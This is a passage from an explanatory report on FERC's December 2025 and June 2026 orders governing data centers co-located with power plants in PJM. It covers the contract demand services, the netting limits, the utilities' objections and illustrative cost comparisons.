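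These upgrades keep the grid reliable when a plant's output goes elsewhere. *FERC delivers firm guidance on electricity to AI industry* (Behr, 2025) describes them as allowing the same amount of power to flow in from more distant sources. They don't add generation. The plant must also give up its right to sell PJM the portion of its capacity that serves a load outside network service. Rosner argued that contract demand lowers costs for everyone because PJM procures less capacity for the data center. But if the 900 MW generator in Rosner's example were an existing plant that had been selling all its capacity to PJM, PJM would have 100 MW of new demand and 900 MW less supply, so its margin would shrink by 1,000 MW. Leaving reserves aside, the margin would shrink by the same amount if the data center took network service and the plant kept selling to PJM.

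The transmission savings may be real, but the shortage of generation remains. According to Rosner, PJM announced the day before the order that its 2027/2028 capacity auction had fallen short of the reliability requirement. FERC still found too little evidence to order changes to the capacity market, and repeated that load growth strains supply whether or not the load is co-located.

### Quicker routes for new generators

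FERC gave PJM 60 days to file most of the new rules, but only 30 days for those on new power plants, which it wanted to bring online sooner. FERC told PJM to make clear that a new generator serving a co-located load can:

- Request a grid connection smaller than its full output. A 1,000 MW plant that supplies 900 MW to a data center could ask to send only 100 MW to the grid, which may require fewer upgrades.
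- Move through the study process faster if its request requires no further studies and no payment for network upgrades.
- Begin operating under provisional service, at whatever level the grid can already handle, while the work for its full connection continues.
- Use spare room at another generator's connection, if the other generator offers it and no new upgrades are necessary.

Most of this restated options that PJM's tariff already contained. Chang pointed out that the order did nothing about the backlog of generators waiting to connect, which had driven the interest in co-location. FERC favored faster studies for new generation paired with new load but did not order them. PJM was already considering such an expedited process, along with other measures for large loads, and its members had rejected a whole set of proposals in November, Behr reported. FERC ordered PJM to report within 30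 days on the status of these efforts and to say when it expected to file each one.

### Customers with on-site generation

FERC kept netting but told PJM to propose a limit, in megawatts, on how much load a customer may net at one location, so that smaller customers could continue under the old rules. Customers already using those rules may continue for three years from the order, until 18 December 2028. FERC chose that period to match the time PJM needs to buy replacement capacity. A customer that had signed a contract specifically to set up on-site generation may keep netting for the rest of the contract's current term.

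Municipal utilities and cooperatives that use such generation to serve their own customers have separate rules. FERC did not change those rules because they already cap the total across PJM, at 3,000 MW according to the transmission owners. The transition met part of PSE&G's demand that existing customers keep the treatment they had relied on, but it only postpones the change for a large industrial site without a qualifying contract.

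### State authority and Constellation's complaint

FERC kept the usual division of authority, in which states regulate retail sales and FERC regulates transmission service and generators' connections to the interstate grid. It added that states control where plants are built and which of them may serve co-located load. In the presentation *Summary of FERC's December 18, 2025 Order on Co-Located Load*, PJM lawyer Stanisz (2026) described this as regulatory overlap rather than the gap that some parties had feared.

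FERC declined to settle who has authority over connecting a retail load to the interstate grid through a co-location arrangement. It said it did not need to, because it could regulate the generator and the eligible customer. This let FERC rule on PJM without deciding the larger question in the energy secretary's national proposal. PJM and others had argued that FERC should wait for the proceeding on that proposal. FERC replied that it was free to decide individual cases before making general rules.

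State franchise laws still apply, and Chang thought that because of them the model might be viable in only a limited number of states.

FERC granted Constellation's complaint in part. It agreed that the tariff lacked rules for generators serving isolated loads, but it refused to write PJM's old guidance document into the tariff because PJM had withdrawn the document and because the document lacked terms that FERC now considered necessary. Constellation got a lawful way to set up the arrangement it wanted, but not the exemption from transmission service. FERC also denied the power producers' request to pause the case for settlement talks.

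### The vote and first reactions

Laura Swett, who was chairman by the time of the order, and David LaCerte had joined the commission since the Susquehanna decision. Rosner and Chang agreed with the result but wrote concurrences to add their own views. Rosner presented the new services as a way to avoid unnecessary construction, while Chang focused on the costs that might still fall on other customers. Commissioner Lindsay See, who had voted against the Susquehanna amendment, supported what she called an "options-based approach." She said at the meeting that if a load chooses not to be network load, "that choice needs to be enforceable," and that FERC still had work to do on allocating costs (*PJM Co-location Proceeding*). According to Behr, LaCerte praised the unanimous vote, called the order a leap forward for President Trump's agenda and blamed the Biden administration's policies for the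 problem.

Power-plant owners looked like the early winners, because those with existing plants now had a recognized way to contract directly with data centers. Utility Dive reported that analysts at the research firm Capstone called the order a "major victory" for companies with gas and nuclear plants in PJM. Bloomberg Government's *Vistra and Talen Among Winners in FERC Data Center Order* (2025) quoted them as naming Vistra and Talen among those that would benefit. The generators' trade group, the Electric Power Supply Association, was more restrained and called the order a "first step." The cost of the new services was still unknown, and an owner could face a large bill for upgrades before selling any power to its new customer.

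Neither Utility Dive's nor Behr's report on the order quoted a data-center company. Caitlin Marquis of Advanced Energy United, a clean-energy trade group, told Behr that co-location could make new generation projects easier to finance by giving large customers more certainty when they contract with them. PJM said it was reviewing the order and that its board still intended to send FERC its own proposal on large loads. According to FERC (2026), Exelon and FirstEnergy, acting for their utilities, were the only transmission owners to request rehearing.

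## The June 2026 order on prices and terms, and what followed

FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on 18 June, ruled on objections to the December order, the tariff language PJM had filed in February, and the briefs about the new services. It kept the basic scheme but set aside parts of it in favor of customers who generate power on their own sites. These customers can now take the new services, which FERC had offered only to co-located loads. Some factories that produce steam and electricity together can also keep netting without the new size limit.

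### The utilities' objections

Exelon and FirstEnergy wanted FERC to abandon the contract demand services. They argued that the tariff had already been clear, since anyone could take network or point-to-point service, and that Talen's decision to move its Susquehanna customer in front of the meter proved that network service worked. FERC answered that one company's decision to give up on co-location did not show that the co-location rules were clear, and might show that they were unclear.

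The utilities' better argument, about engineering, was that a data center affects the grid in the same way however PJM bills it, and that reliability would suffer if planners had to "pretend a 500 MW load is only 50 MW". FERC replied that the need for many upgrades depends on how much power flows over the lines, so a load that equipment holds to 50 MW should require fewer of them. PJM may still study the full 500 MW for upgrades that address stability or voltage. The utilities had conceded that equipment limiting a load's use of the grid might change the need for upgrades. FERC's position is more persuasive, provided that the equipment works.

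The utilities doubted that it would, and pointed out that a penalty charged afterwards does not undo the damage from a failed protection scheme. FERC called these objections premature because the December order had not settled the technical requirements or the penalties. It added that PJM's studies would cover any risk that remained with the equipment in place.

They also cited a 2020 precedent in which FERC refused to let Amtrak, the passenger railroad, exclude the power it got from a nearby plant from its network charges. FERC said that case was different because Amtrak wanted to pay for less than its full demand while keeping the right to draw all of it whenever the plant was unavailable. The distinction is sound, because a contract demand customer gives up that right.

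The two companies opposed making a plant's owner pay for the upgrades needed when its output goes to a data center. They wanted all transmission customers to share the cost, as happens when ordinary load grows. They feared that a data center whose supplier had paid for specific upgrades would avoid paying its share of the wider grid's costs. FERC said it had only clarified an existing rule, under which an owner whose plant loses capacity because of a technological change must pay for any resulting upgrades. FERC added that paying for them does not excuse the data center's eligible customer from transmission charges.

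FERC dismissed several of the objections, including the claim that the new services unduly favor co-located loads, partly because the services' terms were not yet final. The utilities therefore seem free to raise the same objections against the terms FERC set in June.

### Constellation and the boundary with the states

Constellation asked FERC to limit states' authority. It pointed out that a power plant often sells electricity to a retail supplier, which resells it to the data center. FERC confirmed that it alone regulates the sale to the supplier, but it would not narrow the states' authority to divide transmission charges among retail customers.

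Constellation said it asked because some utilities wanted their state commissions to let them demand financial security from data centers, calculated as if each one paid for network service on its gross demand. FERC ruled that these security agreements were outside the case, though it repeated that customers must be able to choose the other services. A data center with the right to pay for only 100 MW might therefore still have to post security for 500 MW.

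Constellation did better on the definition of co-located load. PJM proposed to replace the point of interconnection in FERC's definition with the point where ownership of the connecting equipment changes from the developer to the transmission owner. PJM said this would be easier to administer. Constellation reported that a transmission owner had refused to study one of its projects unless Constellation handed over certain equipment. The transfer would have moved the ownership boundary, so the data center would no longer have counted as co-located. Exelon replied that one company's experience did not prove a general policy, and denied trying to keep large loads from getting service. FERC rejected PJM's wording, as it had in April, because PJM had not adequately explained the change.

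### What the environmental groups asked

Earthjustice, the Environmental Defense Fund and Sierra Club argued that even a data center that pays for network service on its gross demand may pay far less than the cost of the lines built because of it. They gave the example of a $5.08 billion set of transmission projects that PJM had approved. A 1,000 MW data center making up 7 percent of its zone's peak would contribute $203 million toward those projects.

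Seven percent of $5.08 billion is about $356 million, so the example's lower figure must rest on some further assumption. More importantly, the example compares one customer's payment with the cost of a whole portfolio, which that customer did not cause alone. The point behind the example is stronger, because a charge based on a customer's share of the peak doesn't reflect whether that customer caused an expensive upgrade. FERC declined to take up the question, saying it belonged in a separate proceeding with its own record.

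### Netting up to 50 MW

In December, FERC had ordered a limit on netting, and PJM proposed to set it at 50 MW per location. Constellation thought this was too high and unfair to co-located loads, which would get no netting. Industrial customers and Amtrak wanted at least 200 MW. Eastman Chemical, for example, has 194 MW of generation at its plant in Kingsport, Tennessee.

FERC accepted 50 MW as a balance between the two risks. A higher limit would oblige PJM to serve more load it had not planned for, while a lower one might restrict netting more than necessary. FERC relied on its discretion to draw the line, not on a formula. It also accepted PJM's proposal not to count backup generators that run only when the regional power system is in trouble.

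FERC rejected PJM's plan for applying the limit, which would have measured the capacity of the generators on the site and denied netting entirely to any customer above 50 MW. A customer that went from serving 50 MW with its own generators to serving 50.1 MW would have lost all its netting, though its effect on the grid would barely have changed. FERC ordered PJM to measure load instead and to let every customer net the first 50 MW. A factory that serves 120 MW from its own generators can therefore subtract 50 MW and must pay for network service on the other 70 MW, unless it switches to contract demand.

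Industrial customers had also objected to the entire change. They argued that FERC had no authority over generation on the customer's side of a retail meter, that it had not given them fair warning, and that making their generators uneconomic amounted to taking private property without compensation. FERC replied that it was regulating the price of interstate transmission, which is clearly within its authority, and that it had specifically mentioned behind-the-meter generation in its 2025 questions. It dismissed the property claim as premature and added that a just and reasonable rate is not a taking.

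FERC allowed one exemption, for certain factories where the same process makes both steam and electricity. The production line stops without the steam, so when the generator fails, most of the factory's demand disappears too, and PJM does not suddenly have to serve it. FERC told PJM to create a process for exempting these plants if they are qualifying facilities, a category with special rights under a 1978 federal law, and can show that their load drops when the generator fails. PJM had proposed exempting every existing qualifying facility over 50 MW, but FERC refused because many of them could keep drawing power from the grid after their generators failed.

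FERC also accepted broad protection for existing contracts. It covers many kinds of contract in effect on 18 December 2025, including construction contracts for generators that were not yet running, as well as renewals and extensions that those contracts already allow. Some customers could therefore keep netting above 50 MW long after the general transition ends in December 2028.

### Terms of the new services

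PJM sent FERC an illustrative tariff for the new services along with its brief. FERC treated the illustrative tariff as evidence, set its own rates and terms, and ordered PJM and the transmission owners to write them into PJM's tariff.

PJM wanted some form of service to cover every megawatt of a data center's gross demand. The customer would reserve firm contract demand for whatever the generator could not supply and request non-firm contract demand equal to the generator's share. PJM could then study what would happen if the data center unexpectedly drew the generator's share from the grid. On any given day, the customer could reserve some or all of the non-firm amount if the grid had spare capacity.

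Customers cannot combine either kind of contract demand with network service at the same delivery point. PJM does not plan for the future growth of customers using contract demand, so a data center that expects to expand cannot assume the grid will be ready.

Customers with behind-the-meter generation who take the new services face the same equipment requirements and penalties as co-located loads. In an emergency, PJM can curtail non-firm contract demand without notice. It does this before it calls on customers in its demand response programs, who are paid to reduce consumption.

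Constellation wanted the tariff to give customers an "option to take" interim network service, but FERC accepted PJM's wording, an "option to seek" it, because PJM must first find that it can provide the service reliably. The Data Center Coalition objected that PJM's proposal would stop a data center from using its own generator while PJM was curtailing its grid supply. This would remove much of the reason to co-locate while waiting for upgrades. Even the transmission owners did not object to letting the generator run, as long as PJM had safeguards against unauthorized use of the grid.

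Developers also wanted deadlines for PJM's necessary studies of existing plants. FERC refused because the December order had not required any. It did stop PJM from making owners replace their existing connection agreements before serving a data center. It also saw no reason owners could not rely on studies PJM had already completed. The request for transmission service still needs its own study. Invenergy, a power developer, warned that studying the generator and the load separately could lead to duplicate or unnecessary upgrades, but FERC said combining the studies was beyond the scope of the case.

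### A 500 MW data center beside a nuclear plant

Suppose a data center uses 500 MW around the clock and sits beside an existing nuclear plant large enough to supply it. The illustrative rates per megawatt-year are $50,000 for transmission, as in the hypothetical zone used earlier to compare gross and net demand, $1,000 for regulation and black start together, and $100,000 for capacity. The example assumes that a megawatt of firm contract demand costs the same as a megawatt of network service. It leaves out energy, other ancillary services, upgrades and equipment.

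| | Network service | 100 MW firm contract demand | Non-firm contract demand at 0 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | $25 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Regulation and black start | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Capacity | $50 million | $10 million | nothing |
| Annual total | $75.5 million | $15.5 million | $0.5 million |
| If the nuclear plant trips | The data center can draw all 500 MW from the grid | It must cut its withdrawals to 100 MW | It can draw nothing |

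To keep its computers on after a trip, the data center needs backup generators or batteries for 400 MW if it has the firm reservation, or for all 500 MW if it has the zero reservation. Non-firm service is little use in a sudden failure because customers must reserve it beforehand.

The table overstates the benefit of avoiding network service, because most of the difference is the capacity charge, and a plant serving a contract demand customer must give up the matching capacity sales to PJM. At the same illustrative price, the plant would lose $40 million a year in the second case and $50 million in the third, the same amounts the data center saves on capacity. Together, the plant and the data center save only the transmission charges, $20 million or $25 million a year, and from this they must pay for upgrades, protection equipment and backup power.

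Constellation proposed changing this part of the calculation so that a plant would keep its capacity rights if the data center agreed to switch to backup power or shut down in an emergency, freeing the plant to supply the grid. FERC refused because a plant that sells capacity must offer its power into PJM's day-ahead market throughout the year, not just in emergencies. Under Constellation's plan, PJM would have paid full price for an inferior product. That is a fair objection to full payment, but power that reliably becomes available in an emergency still has some value.

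The data center in the third column pays nothing toward the lines, so Commissioner Chang remained worried about cost shifts. FERC considered an additional "grid reliance" charge but put off the decision until it had experience with the new services, according to Troutman Energy Report. Chang supported the delay in a concurrence and said she was ready to consider new filings or complaints, or to have FERC act on its own, if serious cost shifts appeared.

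That experience could be slow to come, because PJM had proposed to start the new services on 1 June 2029. It cited its three-year capacity auction schedule and the time needed to update its software. Vistra answered that the auction schedule was no reason to delay services that involve no capacity purchase, and that PJM's forecasts for the next auctions already included the large loads likely to arrive by then. The Data Center Coalition also wanted an earlier date. FERC ordered PJM to provide more information on timing.

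### Compliance filings and the wider large-load cases

PJM and the transmission owners each had 60 days, until 17 August 2026, to file their tariff revisions. PJM's revisions had to include the load-based netting limit, the exemption process for factories, the original definition of co-located load and the terms of the new services.

On the day of the June order, FERC also opened a separate show-cause case, docket EL26-67, on large loads that are not co-located with generation. Industrial customers had argued in the co-location case that a factory able to cut its consumption at critical times deserved the same choice of services as one with a generator. FERC rejected the comparison because a load with its own generator regularly relies on it, whereas a flexible load without one generally gets all its power from the grid, even if it sometimes uses less. This difference justifies different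 charges for everyday use, but it is a less convincing reason to deny the flexible load a firm limit on its withdrawals. In the new case, FERC is asking whether PJM's tariff should offer services for such customers.

The same case covers how large loads apply for service. FERC asked PJM to justify having a tariff that lacks clear application and study procedures, including a non-refundable fee and requirements that grow stricter as a project advances. These measures are meant to discourage developers from filing speculative requests or filing the same project in several places. The environmental groups had complained in the co-location docket that double-counted data centers were inflating PJM's forecasts, and FERC pointed them to this case.

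In October, FERC separately rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation. The following month, PJM returned to the idea of coordinated studies, which FERC had declined to require in June. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and generators together in a single one-year review. Other grid operators filed their own proposals, some focused on flexible loads or on rules for customers that bring their own capacity.
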